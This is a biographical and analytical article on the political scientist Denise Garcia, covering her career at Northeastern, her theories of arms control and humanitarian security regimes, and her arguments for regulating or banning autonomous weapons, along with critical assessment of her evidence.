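# Denise Garcia: career and work on arms control norms and autonomous weapons

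## Education, university posts and teaching

Denise Garcia is a Brazilian political scientist who studies how states come to accept limits on their weapons. She is a professor at Northeastern University in Boston, where she teaches politics and international affairs. Her books cover small arms, disarmament diplomacy and the military use of artificial intelligence. Since 2014 she has also followed the United Nations talks in Geneva on autonomous weapons.

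Garcia studied how states agree on common rules for older weapons, such as rifles and landmines, before asking the same question about military AI. She has also taken part in the diplomacy she writes about. Northwestern University's *Breathing Oxygen into a Failing World Order*, the announcement of a lecture she gave in October 2026, describes more than a decade of "participant observation", or research from inside the process. In those years she sat on an expert panel in Berlin that advised the Geneva talks and on a Global Commission on the military use of AI. Few academics have had that access, but it also means she has a stake in the outcome of the negotiations she describes.

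Several terms recur in Garcia's work. An international norm is a shared standard of how states ought to behave, whether or not it is written in a treaty. A regime is the set of rules, norms and procedures that states accept in one area, such as landmines. International humanitarian law (IHL) limits how the parties to a war may fight. At an event on military robots that Garcia organised at Northeastern in November 2013, the roboticist Noel Sharkey based much of his case on two principles of IHL, according to *The humanitarian case against killer robots* (2013). The principle of distinction requires an attacker to tell combatants from civilians. The principle of proportionality forbids an attack on a military target if the expected loss of civilian life is excessive compared with the military gain.

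An autonomous weapon, which campaigners call a "killer robot", selects and attacks targets without further human action once someone has activated it. A remotely piloted drone is not an autonomous weapon if its pilot picks the target. The two principles matter here because both require judgement, and no person exercises that judgement at the moment an autonomous weapon attacks.

### Brazil, Geneva and Harvard

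Garcia grew up in Brazil and earned a bachelor's degree in international relations from the University of Brasília in 1994, according to *Denise Garcia*, a profile by the Boston public broadcaster WGBH. She earned her master's and doctorate at the Graduate Institute in Geneva. *Killer Robots* (2015), an item in the institute's alumni news, dates the master's to 1999 and the doctorate to 2006. WGBH dates the master's to 2000, but the institute awarded the degree and is the better authority. The institute gives the subject as political science, while WGBH gives it as international relations and international law. Garcia lived in Geneva for several years and worked there for the United Nations and other international organisations.

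Garcia then spent three years at Harvard as a research fellow at the Belfer Center for Science and International Affairs, the university's centre for security policy. She worked in its International Security Program and its Intrastate Conflict Program. Biographies describe the post in different ways because the second program, on wars within states, belonged to the World Peace Foundation. She must have done much of the Harvard work while still a doctoral candidate, since she left for Northeastern in 2006, the year of her doctorate. Her first book, on the spread of small arms, came out that September.

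### Ranks at Northeastern

Garcia joined Northeastern in 2006 as an assistant professor, the entry rank on the American tenure track. The author's note to her *Small Arms and Security* (2006) gives that title. She received tenure, which makes an appointment permanent, in 2013, according to WGBH and the Forum on the Arms Trade's *Denise Garcia*. She was an associate professor, the middle rank, by November of that year and still held that rank on 1 May 2018, when Northeastern Global News' *Here's what makes a great teacher* reported a teaching award.

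It is less clear when Garcia became a full professor. In its biography of her as a member of the Global Commission, HCSS, a think tank in The Hague, lists her as "full Professor" at Northeastern "since 2006". Records from 2006 to 2018 show that this date is wrong. The biography most likely combines the year she arrived with the rank she held when it was written.

The word "professor" alone does not establish Garcia's rank, since American journalists and editors use it for assistant, associate and full professors. A 2017 story, Northeastern Global News' *Northeastern researcher named Nobel Peace Institute Fellow*, calls her a professor and, a few paragraphs later, an associate professor. The word is therefore weak evidence of a full professorship when it appears in the author's note to Garcia (2021), *Contemporary Peace Research and Practice*, an essay for the Toda Peace Institute in Tokyo.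 A December 2023 article, Northeastern Global News' *Military AI*, has "professor of political science and international affairs" in the text and "associate professor" in a photo caption. The caption is probably an old one, since it also includes a research title that had lapsed in 2016. Northwestern University's *Artificial Intelligence and World Politics*, a course listing for autumn 2026, unambiguously calls her a full professor. Her promotion therefore came after May 2018 and probably by the end of 2023, but none of these sources gives the year.

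### Research money, Oslo and the robotics institute

Garcia held the title of Sadeleer Family Research Faculty from 2011 to 2016. The funding originated with a student, Jerome de Sadeleer. According to Ibelle's *The World is My Lab*, he was studying business management when he heard Garcia speak as a guest in an international relations elective and signed up for one of her courses. He later travelled with her to Rio de Janeiro and the Amazon to study climate change as a security problem. In 2011, the year he graduated, he and his brother Amaury persuaded their parents, Stanislas and Isabelle, to pay for her research for five years. Garcia did not yet have tenure, and Jerome de Sadeleer says he was convinced that she was "a huge asset to Northeastern". The family also endowed a scholarship for students of international affairs, and Garcia selects and mentors the recipients.

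Garcia makes a sweeping claim about the grant's effect: "Everything I've done since has been the result of their support." Ibelle was writing for the university's fundraising office, where thanks to donors are to be expected, but the claim is plausible because Garcia's research depends on being present where diplomats meet. "I just need to be able to travel," she told Ibelle, and the article lists Geneva, Brussels, Tokyo, Berlin, Rome and Australia among the places the grant took her. The five years also included her tenure decision, her second book and her first articles on autonomous weapons, so the grant paid for travel while she was changing subject.

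In 2017 Garcia spent several weeks in Oslo as a fellow of the Nobel Institute, in an invitation-only programme whose theme that year was disarmament and the dynamics of armament. Northeastern Global News reported that she was studying whether a treaty banning nuclear weapons would create a new norm against possessing them and lead states to value them less. The nuclear-armed states were planning to modernise their arsenals and keep them indefinitely, so her work raised a hard question for her field about whether a rule can gain force when the states it most concerns reject it. She was also comparing the law on nuclear weapons with that in other areas of arms control.

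During her stay in Oslo, Garcia argued at a symposium for stronger law on both nuclear and autonomous weapons, and for written law where none existed. She also joined a panel in Norway on the morality of artificially intelligent warfare. She said states should agree on norms now, "using precautionary legal frameworks", meaning rules that take effect before harm occurs. She had published a long version of this argument the year before.

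Garcia is a founding faculty member of Northeastern's Institute for Experiential Robotics. Northeastern Global News' *Northeastern University launches Institute for Experiential Artificial Intelligence* (2019) describes the robotics institute, already operating by then, as a place where engineers, ethicists, sociologists and economists together develop machines that can learn and perform human behaviours. Most of its research topics are technical, such as handling unfamiliar objects, inferring what a person intends and keeping autonomous systems secure. Northeastern University's *Institute for Experiential Robotics* also lists the ethics of autonomous robots, the topic closest to Garcia's work. Her biographies mention the founding role but no specific project, so it is hard to tell how much of her research she has done there.

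### The summer programme in Geneva

Garcia has taken students to the United Nations in Geneva since 2007, the year after she joined Northeastern. The course is a "Dialogue of Civilizations", Northeastern's name for a short course abroad led by one of its teachers. WGBH gives its full title as "Global Governance of International Security & the World Politics of Diplomacy" and names the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research as a partner. The pandemic stopped it in 2020 and 2021. It ran for the fifteenth time in summer 2023 and was then the university's longest-running Dialogue, according to Northeastern Global News' *Geneva is the hub of world politics*.

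Most of the teaching takes place in private meetings over several weeks, where students question ambassadors and officials from bodies such as the World Health Organization and the World Intellectual Property Organization. They also meet at least four people or organisations that have won the Nobel Peace Prize. In 2023 they met Scott Miller, then the American ambassador to Switzerland. Ibelle reports that an earlier group spent an hour with Michael Møller, the head of the UN's Geneva office, and met privately with the nuclear disarmament campaigner Beatrice Fihn some months before the 2017 peace prize recognised work on nuclear disarmament. One student told Northeastern Global News that the UN library was the classroom and that ambassadors, think-tank experts and humanitarian workers were the professors.

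Some groups of students have also watched negotiations. Northeastern Global News mentions sessions on the Arms Trade Treaty, which sets rules for the international sale of conventional weapons, and on a proposed treaty to regulate autonomous weapons.

Accounts from around 2018 describe a six-week course, with several dozen students in one case. Those from 2023 onwards describe a month-long course, and Garcia says she takes 20 students a year. Applicants come from every college of the university and from subjects as different as neuroscience and music. In 2023 Garcia built the course around AI in international politics, which drew in computer scientists. One of them, Armaan Agrawal, enrolled to learn about autonomous weapons. He said he used to think only about the product, and that after Geneva he began to think about its effect on the world. Another, Rajiv Iyer, said the first two years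 of a computing degree are mostly about design and code, with little on what software does to people.

Garcia runs the course partly because it takes her to Geneva, where states discuss autonomous weapons. "I have to be there for my own research," she told the news service. She also claims that 20 students a year have an enormous "multiplying effect" for peace. There is little evidence for this. She says the course has led to jobs and careers and that she usually meets former students working in Geneva when she goes there, but the university has published testimonials rather than figures on what graduates went on to do.

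### Courses and awards

Garcia teaches international law in Boston every semester, according to HCSS. The course, as described in Northeastern University's catalogue, covers basic elements such as states, treaties and diplomatic relations, followed by human rights, humanitarian law and the world courts.

The newer course is Artificial Intelligence and World Politics, which Garcia was preparing to start in 2025 when HCSS published its biography of her. Northeastern's catalogue now includes the course, and the university's *Program requirements* count it towards a bachelor's degree in AI and international affairs. Neither lists a teacher or a term, so they do not establish whether Garcia has taught it in Boston. There is firmer evidence from Northwestern University, near Chicago, which scheduled the course under her name for Tuesdays and Thursdays in autumn 2026, when she was a visiting professor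 there. The Roberta Buffett Institute's *2026 News* (2026) has the recording of her October lecture, which confirms that she was on campus.

The two universities' course descriptions are nearly identical, so both evidently offer the same course. It covers the AI policies that states have adopted, then AI's effects on great-power rivalry, humanitarian aid, the UN's development goals and war. Its premise is that AI is now developing faster than diplomats can negotiate rules for it, and students examine which changes to global institutions might close that gap.

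Garcia has won two teaching awards, one from her college and one from the whole university. Ibelle gives 2016 for the college award and Northeastern University's *Denise Garcia*, her faculty page, gives 2017; either could be right. The faculty page lists the university award under 2018–2019 in one place and 2019 in another, but Northeastern Global News reported it on 1 May 2018 as that year's award, so 2018 is right. According to the same story, Garcia's courses tended to fill within an hour of being posted and students queued at her office hours.

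## Books and articles on small arms and disarmament, 2005–2015

In her early research, Garcia asked why governments began to treat small arms as an international problem. In *Norm Building in the Evolution of the Control of Small Arms* (2005), she argues that these weapons received no separate attention in arms control until the 1990s, when governments and campaigners started to write standards for them, especially against illicit trafficking. Her working paper *Making New International Norms* cites a 1997 definition from a UN expert panel. Under this definition, small arms are pistols, rifles, sub-machine guns and light machine guns, while light weapons include heavy machine guns, portable missile launchers and mortars of less than 100 mm calibre. The panel also listed landmines, under ammunition and explosives, and Garcia draws parallels between the landmine and small arms issues.

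### Leading and failed norms

In her first book, *Small Arms and Security* (2006), Garcia judges whether a norm has emerged by how far states, regions and international organisations have built it into their policies and practices. By this measure, a norm can be well advanced without a treaty, and many declarations are not enough to make it strong.

Garcia finds the most progress on the norms that states should destroy surplus weapons, regulate the brokers who arrange arms deals, and mark weapons and keep records so that investigators can trace them. She classes three others as failed or weaker: openness about arms transfers, regulation of civilian gun ownership, and a ban on selling weapons to non-state actors such as rebel groups.

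The leading norms constrain governments relatively little, since a state can destroy old rifles and license brokers while still arming whomever it likes. The weaker norms would expose or limit a state's own choices. Garcia similarly notes that negotiators had dealt mostly with illicit arms and with suppliers, and argues that rules must also cover legal weapons and the demand for them.

Garcia had once been more hopeful about transparency. In an earlier paper, *Analyzing the Issue of Curbing the Unrestricted Availability and Proliferation*, she used it as her example of a norm on the rise, but by 2006 she had placed it among the failures and weaker cases.

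### Moral progress in disarmament

In her second book, *Disarmament Diplomacy and Human Security*, Garcia (2011) examines three cases: the campaign for an Arms Trade Treaty, the rules on small arms together with the Geneva Declaration on Armed Violence, a diplomatic initiative, and the ban on cluster munitions. The Arms Trade Treaty case concerns the supply of weapons, and the case that includes the Geneva Declaration concerns demand.

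Garcia argues that states accepted new rules in an area so close to their national security because campaigners and other outside groups had gained influence over how states buy and manage arms. Governments used to decide these matters alone. She concludes that states will face more multilateral restrictions on their arms and have less sovereignty over them. She considers this moral progress because the new rules put people's safety first, and she holds that international relations make little progress without progress in international law.

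Moral progress is harder to establish than the emergence of a norm. It would require the rules to make people safer, and by 2011 there had been little time to see whether they did. The Convention on Cluster Munitions had entered into force only in August 2010, and formal negotiations on an Arms Trade Treaty would not begin until 2012. The cases were better evidence of what states were willing to agree to than of how they would act in a war.

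### The humanitarian security regime

Garcia gave such cases a common theory in *Humanitarian security regimes* (2015), an article in *International Affairs*. She defines these regimes as "driven by altruistic imperatives". They prohibit or restrict conduct, impede a lethal technology or ban a category of weapon. Their chief goals are to reduce human suffering, prohibit harm and protect victims, including people a weapon has already injured.

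Garcia describes ordinary arms control as regulating weapons according to military necessity and economic benefit, whereas a humanitarian security regime concerns everyone's security, including that of people whose governments own none of the weapons. The main theory of regimes explains them by the benefits to the states that design them. Garcia argues that this theory cannot account for rules meant to prevent suffering, and that scholars should measure a regime's success by its effect on people's livelihoods.

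Three conditions allow a regime of this kind to emerge. Delegitimization usually comes first. A weapon or practice gradually loses its prestige and legal authority, until governments see it as marginal and then as illegal. The second condition is "multilevel agency", Garcia's term for the joint work of governments and outside groups that brings this about. Researchers and campaigners produce credible evidence of harm and persuade one government to become the "champion state". That government gathers a core group from several regions, which drafts UN resolutions, holds workshops and presses other governments to act. The third condition is concern for reputation. States want to look like normal members of the international community, so a government that breaks a new norm suffers politically.

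Garcia pairs these conditions with three characteristics of the regimes themselves:

- **Effects-based goals.** Negotiators start from what a weapon does to people and not from its military value.
- **A distinctive set of actors.** The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) is essential to it. Other scholars had treated the ICRC as one member of an activist network, but Garcia sets it apart because it produces evidence grounded in law, has unusual access to armed forces and has moral authority as guardian of the Geneva Conventions.
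- **A humanitarian law framework.** IHL already forbids weapons that cause unnecessary suffering and requires states to check whether new weapons would be lawful, so a new ban extends rules that states have accepted.

Garcia treats the coalition around the ICRC as both a cause of these regimes and part of their definition. A ban that states reached without the ICRC would not fully fit her category, so her cases cannot show that its involvement was necessary.

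Her evidence comes from public documents, meetings and negotiations that she observed, and private conversations in New York and Geneva. She held the conversations under the Chatham House Rule, which lets a listener use what people say without identifying them. Readers therefore cannot check a footnote that reads only "Private conversations, Geneva, 2013", and many of her contacts were campaigning for the treaties or leading the negotiations. The choice of cases is also a weakness. In 2006 Garcia compared three failing norms with three leading ones, but the three cases she examines in detail in 2015 all ended in treaties, so they cannot show whether the same conditions are present when a campaign fails.

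### Landmines and cluster munitions

The landmine ban is the model's original case. Campaigners founded the International Campaign to Ban Landmines in October 1992. According to Garcia, mines were first treated as a humanitarian question that year, in testimony at a US Senate hearing involving refugees from Cambodia. Doctors working for the ICRC and other organisations documented the injuries. The ICRC then also challenged the military argument for mines in a 1996 study, which concluded that they were slow to lay and restricted an army's own tactics.

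Canada became the champion state in 1996, when its foreign minister, Lloyd Axworthy, invited other countries to create a ban. Australia and the United States accused him of grandstanding. The Mine Ban Treaty opened for signature outside the usual UN channels in December 1997 and entered into force in March 1999. It forbids parties to use, produce, stockpile or transfer anti-personnel mines and requires them to clear mined land. It was also the first treaty to require each party "in a position to do so" to help a weapon's victims.

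Cluster munitions scatter bomblets over a wide area, and those that fail to explode remain dangerous for years. According to Garcia, Israel fired about four million bomblets into Lebanon in 2006. After UN talks in Geneva failed that year, Norway began a separate process, and in February 2007, 46 states committed to negotiating a ban. Some governments still hoped for a technical solution and pointed to the M-85, a bomblet with a self-destruct mechanism, as the best model available. A study by campaigning organisations found that it failed more often than expected and still contaminated the ground. In December 2008, 94 states signed the Convention on Cluster Munitions.

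### The Arms Trade Treaty through the model

The Arms Trade Treaty is a less obvious fit because it bans no weapon. In Garcia's account, the practice that lost legitimacy was selling arms without regard to whether the buyer would use them to violate IHL or human rights law. Her main evidence is that, from 2006 onwards, more than 80 per cent of states said they wanted both bodies of law at the core of the treaty.

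The push for an arms trade treaty is an example of multilevel agency, because individuals, campaign groups and governments all took part. A group of Nobel Peace Prize laureates led by Oscar Arias began the effort in the 1990s. Amnesty International, Oxfam and a network of small-arms groups later formed the Control Arms campaign. In March 2004 Britain's foreign secretary, Jack Straw, offered his support, and Britain became the champion state. France, Norway and the European Union followed, and a core group drafted the UN resolution of 2006. In 2007, 101 states sent the UN their views on a treaty.

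The order of events does not quite match the theory that authoritative evidence helps create a regime. Garcia gives a key role to three studies that circulated at the UN in autumn 2007. One estimated that conflict had cost Africa about $18 billion a year since 1990, roughly as much as the continent received in aid. By then Britain had backed the treaty for three years and the General Assembly had already voted for it once, so the studies may have strengthened the campaign but cannot have started it. The ICRC's work on arms availability, which dates from 1999, is a better candidate for evidence that helped start the campaign.

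Support in the General Assembly was high from the first vote:

| Date | Decision | For | Against | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2006 | Resolution 61/89, on common standards for arms transfers | 153 | 1 (United States) | 24 |
| 30 October 2009 | Draft resolution and timetable for negotiations in 2012 | 153 | 1 (Zimbabwe) | 19 |
| 2 April 2013 | Adoption of the treaty | 154 | 3 (Iran, North Korea, Syria) | 23 |

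The main obstacle was that negotiators had to reach consensus. A month of talks in July 2012 ended without a text, which Garcia attributes to American opposition. Iran, North Korea and Syria blocked consensus in March 2013. A group of states led by Mexico then took the treaty to the General Assembly, where a majority was enough.

Garcia's article gives the final vote as 155 in favour with 22 abstentions in the main text, but as 154 in favour in a footnote. The footnote is right, since the UN's disarmament office recorded 154 votes for, 3 against and 23 abstentions (UNODA, 2013). Angola and Cape Verde said afterwards that they had meant to vote in favour, but that would bring the total to 156, not 155.

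Garcia has the least evidence for the reputation condition. The United States went from sole opponent in 2006 to supporter in 2013, and concern for its image might explain the change. Garcia calls US acceptance of the process significant but does not trace the cause. The Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *UN Arms Trade Treaty* lists China and Russia among the abstainers.

The treaty covers seven categories of major weapons, including tanks and warships, plus small arms and light weapons. According to the United Nations press release *Overwhelming Majority of States in General Assembly Say ‘Yes’*, a party may not approve a transfer if it knows that the arms would be used for genocide, crimes against humanity or war crimes. In other cases the exporting state must assess the risk that the arms would contribute to serious violations. Much of the criticism was about leaving this judgement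 to the exporter. Cuba, Ecuador and Indonesia complained that the text favoured exporters over importers. Pakistan voted for the treaty but saw no clear way to hold exporters to account if they ignored their duties.

Of the norms that Garcia had judged weak in 2006, the treaty strengthened openness by requiring exporters to report their arms sales and transfers. It left civilian gun ownership to national law. It also has no general ban on arming non-state groups, which bore out her earlier scepticism about that norm. Several delegations said that this omission badly weakened the treaty. Nicaragua's delegate, whose country had suffered from the arming of such groups in the 1980s, called the text "dangerous".

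Garcia overstates how quickly the Arms Trade Treaty took effect when she writes that it entered into force faster than any other arms control treaty. It opened for signature in June 2013 and entered into force in December 2014, almost 19 months later. The Mine Ban Treaty took 15 months, according to the dates in her article.

### Whether bans work without the great powers

Garcia sets out the opposing case in the 2015 article. Realist scholars, who explain state conduct by power and self-interest, hold that governments will not limit the weapons most central to their security. Others argue that great powers gain from new regimes or assert their sovereignty by refusing to ratify them. Governments may also make promises to improve their reputation and break them when material interests are at stake. Matthew Waxman and Kenneth Anderson argued in a 2013 essay on autonomous weapons that a ban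 would not work.

Her main reply is that a norm can change the conduct of states that never join the treaty. An activist in Geneva told her, "They may not join the treaty, but the treaty will join them." Garcia says the landmine ban dissuaded Israel from mining the barrier between it and the Palestinian territories. She also notes that Libya under Muammar Gaddafi denied using cluster munitions, and that Russia and Georgia denied or tried to hide their use after the 2008 war. The denials suggest that governments knew the weapon carried a stigma. They are weaker evidence of restraint, because in each case the accusations of use were credible enough for a government to answer them.

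American policy on landmines is better evidence for Garcia's argument. Abramson (2026), in *Countries Leave Mine Ban Treaty*, reports that the United States never joined the treaty but for decades produced no new mines and, until 2024, did not transfer them. It used them once after the treaty took effect, in Afghanistan in 2002. Garcia had written that the United States had not used mines after the first Gulf War, but this exception barely weakens her argument.

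How much the bans prove also depends on how useful the weapons were, and Garcia gives evidence on both sides. She cites senior officers who saw little use for mines or cluster munitions, but says in a footnote that cluster munitions had a vital place in NATO doctrine and made up 80 per cent of American artillery. If the weapons were dispensable, giving them up does not show that states will restrain their core arms. If they were vital, sceptics would expect the biggest producers, which she names as Russia, China and the United States, to stay out of the bans, as they did.

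### The treaties under pressure since 2022

Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022 led its neighbours to reconsider disarmament treaties. In March 2025, the defence ministers of Poland and the three Baltic states recommended leaving the Mine Ban Treaty, citing a greater threat to the NATO members that border Russia and Belarus (Liang, 2025, *Poland, Baltic States to Exit Landmine Ban Treaty*). Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania left that December, and Finland and Poland followed in early 2026. Abramson calls these the most exits from any humanitarian disarmament treaty. Lithuania had already left the Convention on Cluster Munitions in March 2025.

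These exits count against a central part of Garcia's theory. She argues that states that build a humanitarian regime come to see its norms as part of their national security interest. Five parties have now decided that the two conflict, and they gave the reason realists would have predicted. Stohl, in *Undermining a Landmark Landmine Convention*, calls the decision an "erosion" of a 30-year norm. Human Rights Watch's *Leaving the Landmine Ban Treaty Puts Civilians at Risk* (2025) interprets it more as a signal of resolve than as a way to gain a useful weapon. Even on that reading, the governments judged the signal worth the damage to their reputation.

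Ukraine, which remains a party, announced in July 2025 that it was suspending the treaty's operation. The treaty does not allow suspension, or withdrawal by a country at war, and the other parties rejected the move, which shows that most members still defend the rule. There is also some evidence that the norm still has appeal. Lebanon, the Marshall Islands and Tonga have recently joined, and 162 countries remain bound, according to ABC News' *Global land mine casualties hit a 5-year high* (2026).

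The United States has meanwhile abandoned its restraint on anti-personnel mines. In late 2024 the Biden administration announced that it would send them to Ukraine, but it still acknowledged a norm by calling this a "limited exception" to its policy. In December 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth removed the geographic limits on American use and left decisions about some banned types to commanders. The earlier restraint had depended on presidents choosing to continue it.

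Garcia wrote in 2015 that the ban on landmines had created a taboo that made their use by states "almost unthinkable". The ICRC report she cites found only one instance of state use in 2009 and 2010. The campaigners' 2026 survey found new use by Russia, Ukraine, Myanmar, North Korea and Iran. It also recorded 6,929 people killed or injured by mines and unexploded ordnance in 2025, about 84 per cent of them civilians. Human Rights Watch's *Landmines* (2026) links the toll to new use, production and acquisition of mines, but this is only part of the explanation. Syria had 1,602 of the casualties, largely because people were returning home to already contaminated land. The treaty addresses that danger by requiring states to clear mines, so the Syrian figures are not an argument against the ban.

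The cluster munition ban has also failed to restrain the states at war. *Cluster munitions kill, wound over 1,000 globally in 2025* (2026), an Al Jazeera report reprinted by Dominican Republic Post, says campaigners recorded at least 1,063 casualties in 2025, most of them in Ukraine. They found that Russia, Ukraine, Iran, Myanmar and Thailand had used the weapons. B.T.'s *Flere end 1000 er blevet dræbt eller såret af klyngebomber i 2025* (2026) notes that none of the five had signed the convention. Al Jazeera adds Mali to the list, which is a party to the convention. In December 2025, the United States and Russia voted against the annual UN resolution supporting the convention.

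Garcia's model covers how a weapon loses legitimacy but not how it might regain it. The states that left the Mine Ban Treaty are now a direct test of her claim about non-parties. MAG, a demining charity, has asked them to follow the treaty's norms even though they have left, but Finland, Lithuania and Poland plan to start producing mines.

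## The move to autonomous weapons and the work with ICRAC

By 2013 Garcia was extending her work on disarmament to weapons that armies did not yet have. In *Future arms, technologies, and international law*, Garcia (2016) thanks the audiences who heard early versions of the article, the first at a disarmament meeting in Italy in January 2013. The article also covers drones and cyber attacks, so the first version may have had little on autonomous weapons. But the date shows that she was working on new military technology before autonomous weapons came up at the United Nations that spring.

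Christof Heyns, the UN's special rapporteur on extrajudicial executions, raised the issue of autonomous weapons in Geneva with a report on "lethal autonomous robotics" in April 2013. Garcia was spending a month each summer there among disarmament officials and campaigners. In the last year of research for her 2015 article on humanitarian security regimes, apparently 2013, she concentrated on the newer campaigns. She lists Heyns among the people she met, along with members of the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of non-governmental organisations, and of the International Committee for Robot Arms Control (ICRAC), a group of experts. In the article she thanks Heyns and ICRAC's co-founder Noel Sharkey, who spoke at her Northeastern event that November.

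According to Robohub's *Meet the man behind the push to ban killer robots* (2013), Heyns drew heavily on research by Peter Asaro, another ICRAC co-founder. Garcia therefore learned about autonomous weapons from contacts who knew each other's work and mostly agreed on the subject.

### The appeal to Washington

In *The Case Against Killer Robots*, Garcia (2014) called on the United States to lead the drafting of a ban on autonomous weapons. She published it three days before the first UN talks on these weapons opened in Geneva on 13 May 2014. She wrote that the Pentagon planned to reduce human control over unmanned weapons step by step until 2036. She also cited a US government count for 2012, in which 76 countries had drones of some kind and 16 had armed ones.

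In *Foreign Affairs*, Garcia appealed partly to American self-interest. In a passage that Gizmodo highlighted, she argued that the United States would gain "moral legitimacy" by leading a ban, and that it could lose its battlefield advantages as the technology spread. She added in *Global Policy* in February 2015 that autonomous weapons would reach tyrants and hostile armed groups, as drones had begun to do.

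This argument from proliferation is weakened by the fact that armed groups do not sign treaties, so a ban could leave the United States without a weapon its enemies still had. A ban would help if it kept arms companies from developing and selling such weapons, but much of the underlying technology is civilian.

Garcia reworked the article five years later as *Welcome to the World of Killer Robots* (Global Challenges, 2019). She dropped the appeal to American leadership and named the United States and Russia as the countries slowing progress towards new rules.

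Her journalism is also more categorical than her scholarship, which is the better guide to what she can support. In the 2019 version, she writes that drone strikes, as states then conducted them, violated all four branches of law that limit violence in war. In the 2016 scholarly article, she writes that drones are not inherently illegal, that their operators may be fully able to comply with IHL, and that current uses "may disrespect" other branches.

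### A weapon without victims

Garcia based her theory of humanitarian security regimes on weapons that had already injured people. In the conclusion of the 2015 article, she argues that the emerging regime on killer robots nevertheless met most of her conditions. A campaign was under way and UN talks had started, and she expected these to "continue on into negotiations".

She also identifies the main difficulty, which is that there was "no use at all" of killer robots and therefore no evidence of harm. This would make the work of activists and sympathetic governments "substantially harder". Campaigners against landmines and cluster munitions could point to harm from recent use. Even campaigners against nuclear weapons, which no state had used in war since 1945, could call on survivors of Hiroshima and Nagasaki and on evidence from decades of testing.

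Garcia gives great weight to the "champion state", but she names none for killer robots, which was another gap in the model. In an April 2015 essay, she lists Austria, Brazil, Egypt, France, Germany, Switzerland and South Africa among the states that were considering a treaty based on human control or wished to study the idea. None had yet championed a treaty as Canada had championed the landmine ban.

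The best precedent for banning a weapon before its use is the treaty on blinding lasers. Garcia cites it as proof that a norm can bind states outside a treaty, because the United States had said it would not spend money on weapons it could not use. She describes the United States as a non-party, but it joined the laser ban in 2009. In the 2016 article she adds a second example of a preventive ban, the 1899 ban on expanding bullets. This conflicts with a Chinese statement she had quoted a year earlier, that the laser ban was the first prohibition of an inhumane weapon before its use. China was right, because British troops had already fired expanding bullets in colonial wars in the 1890s.

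That leaves blinding lasers as the one clear precedent, though an imperfect one. Anyone could foresee what such a laser would do to a human eye, but the harm from an autonomous weapon depends on which targets its software selects, and the explosive it carries may be ordinary.

Whether there had been "no use at all" also depends on how strictly one reads the definition of an autonomous weapon. In 2019 Garcia described the Harop, an Israeli armed drone, as able to loiter for hours and then select targets on its own, but she called it a forerunner. If the Harop meets the definition, campaigners already had a weapon to investigate. If it does not, the definition is missing a criterion that a treaty would have to add before states could know what they were giving up.

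### Human control or "ethical autonomy"

Garcia's April 2015 essay, published in time for the second round of UN talks, divides the debate into two camps. One wants "meaningful human control", a phrase coined by the British organisation Article 36. Garcia describes three requirements for such control. The people planning an attack must have full information about the target area and the mission's aims. A person must deliberately consider each use of lethal force. Those who assess the information must be answerable for the result.

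The other camp favours "ethical autonomy", which means programming weapons to obey the law. Its supporters expect these weapons to reduce casualties, because robots do not kill out of rage or revenge. They also expect greater precision, faster defence against incoming fire and fewer troops at risk.

Garcia concedes that these "seem to be convincing arguments" but objects that nobody had demonstrated ethical autonomy, and that even if careful states achieved it, less scrupulous ones would get the weapons too. She adds that a coding error could lead a machine to mistake a small child pointing a toy for a kneeling soldier with a gun.

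All three objections concern how well the technology works and who obtains it. Better engineering could answer the first and reduce the third. In 2019 Garcia still wrote that machine vision could not tell a combatant from a child and that the reasoning needed to judge a target was unlikely "in the foreseeable future". AI has advanced so much since then that such forecasts are not a safe basis for a permanent ban.

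Her final objection would apply however advanced the technology became. Programmers may manage to write the law into a weapon's algorithms, she says, but that "will not be good enough", because the decision to kill requires moral judgement, which only people have. In 2019 she went further and suggested that a robot capable of complex decisions about whom to kill might be more threatening than one that confuses civilians with soldiers. A supporter of ethical autonomy can reply that it makes little difference to civilians who are killed whether a person chose the target. The two sides then disagree about whether the way a decision is made matters apart from its results, which no field test can resolve.

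### Preventive security governance

Garcia developed the legal side of her argument in the 2016 article. She defined "preventive security governance" as the codification of specific or new global norms that arise from existing international law. These norms should make clear what states expect of each other where rules are missing or imprecise.

She takes the idea of prevention from environmental law, where it is better developed than in security. Her 2015 article had already explained that precaution in environmental law means that states should act to avoid grave harm even when it is improbable, that supporters of a risky activity should have to show it is safe, and that the people affected should take part in the decision. She admitted that this was still mostly a view of what the law ought to be.

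The 2016 article applies the concept to three technologies:

| Technology | Main problem in Garcia's account | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Armed drones | States use them to kill individuals in countries with which they are not at war | Common norms on their use |
| Autonomous weapons | There may be nobody to hold responsible for an unlawful killing | A treaty banning them in advance |
| Cyber attacks | Attackers are hard to identify, and it is unclear when a cyber attack counts as an armed attack | UN rules, or at best a treaty with a standing emergency-response body |

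Garcia groups drones, robots and cyber attacks together because each lets a state carry out warlike acts without the traditional burdens of war. She has five concerns. States may retreat from accepted law, and they may use these technologies unlawfully inside countries at peace. The technologies could become the normal means of fighting and of killing people anonymously. Because they are unpredictable, it is hard to establish who is to blame. Existing norms are also ambiguous about all three.

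Garcia's legal analysis goes beyond IHL, which applies only in armed conflict. She expects most uses of the new technologies to take place outside war, especially in policing, where human rights law protects the right to life much more strictly. She also considers the law of state responsibility, the law on the use of force and what she calls the "law of the commons", which covers areas such as outer space and the high seas. She suggests that states could treat cyberspace in the same way, as a shared area closed to military use. This is the least realistic of these ideas, since armed forces already depend on the same networks as civilians.

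Article 36 of a 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions gives IHL one preventive tool, a duty to review new weapons. Garcia finds this insufficient because only a handful of states regularly carry out reviews, and secrecy makes the reviews hard for outsiders to judge.

The treaties Garcia had studied before prohibited or regulated particular kinds of weapon. Following Asaro, she wants states to prohibit delegating the authority to kill to any machine. This rule would not go out of date when the hardware changed, but it would be harder to verify. Inspectors can count landmines in a depot, but a drone controlled by a pilot one day might select its own targets after a software update.

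#### The role of scientists

Because there are no victims to testify, Garcia relies on scientists for authority. She uses the political scientist Peter Haas's idea of an "epistemic community", a group of experts who guide governments through technically complex problems. Her main example is an open letter of July 2015. More than 3,000 AI and robotics researchers had signed it by the following year, according to *Stopping ‘Killer Robots’* (Sauer 2016). The signatories warned that autonomous weapons were feasible "within years, not decades" and that an arms race would be a bad idea.

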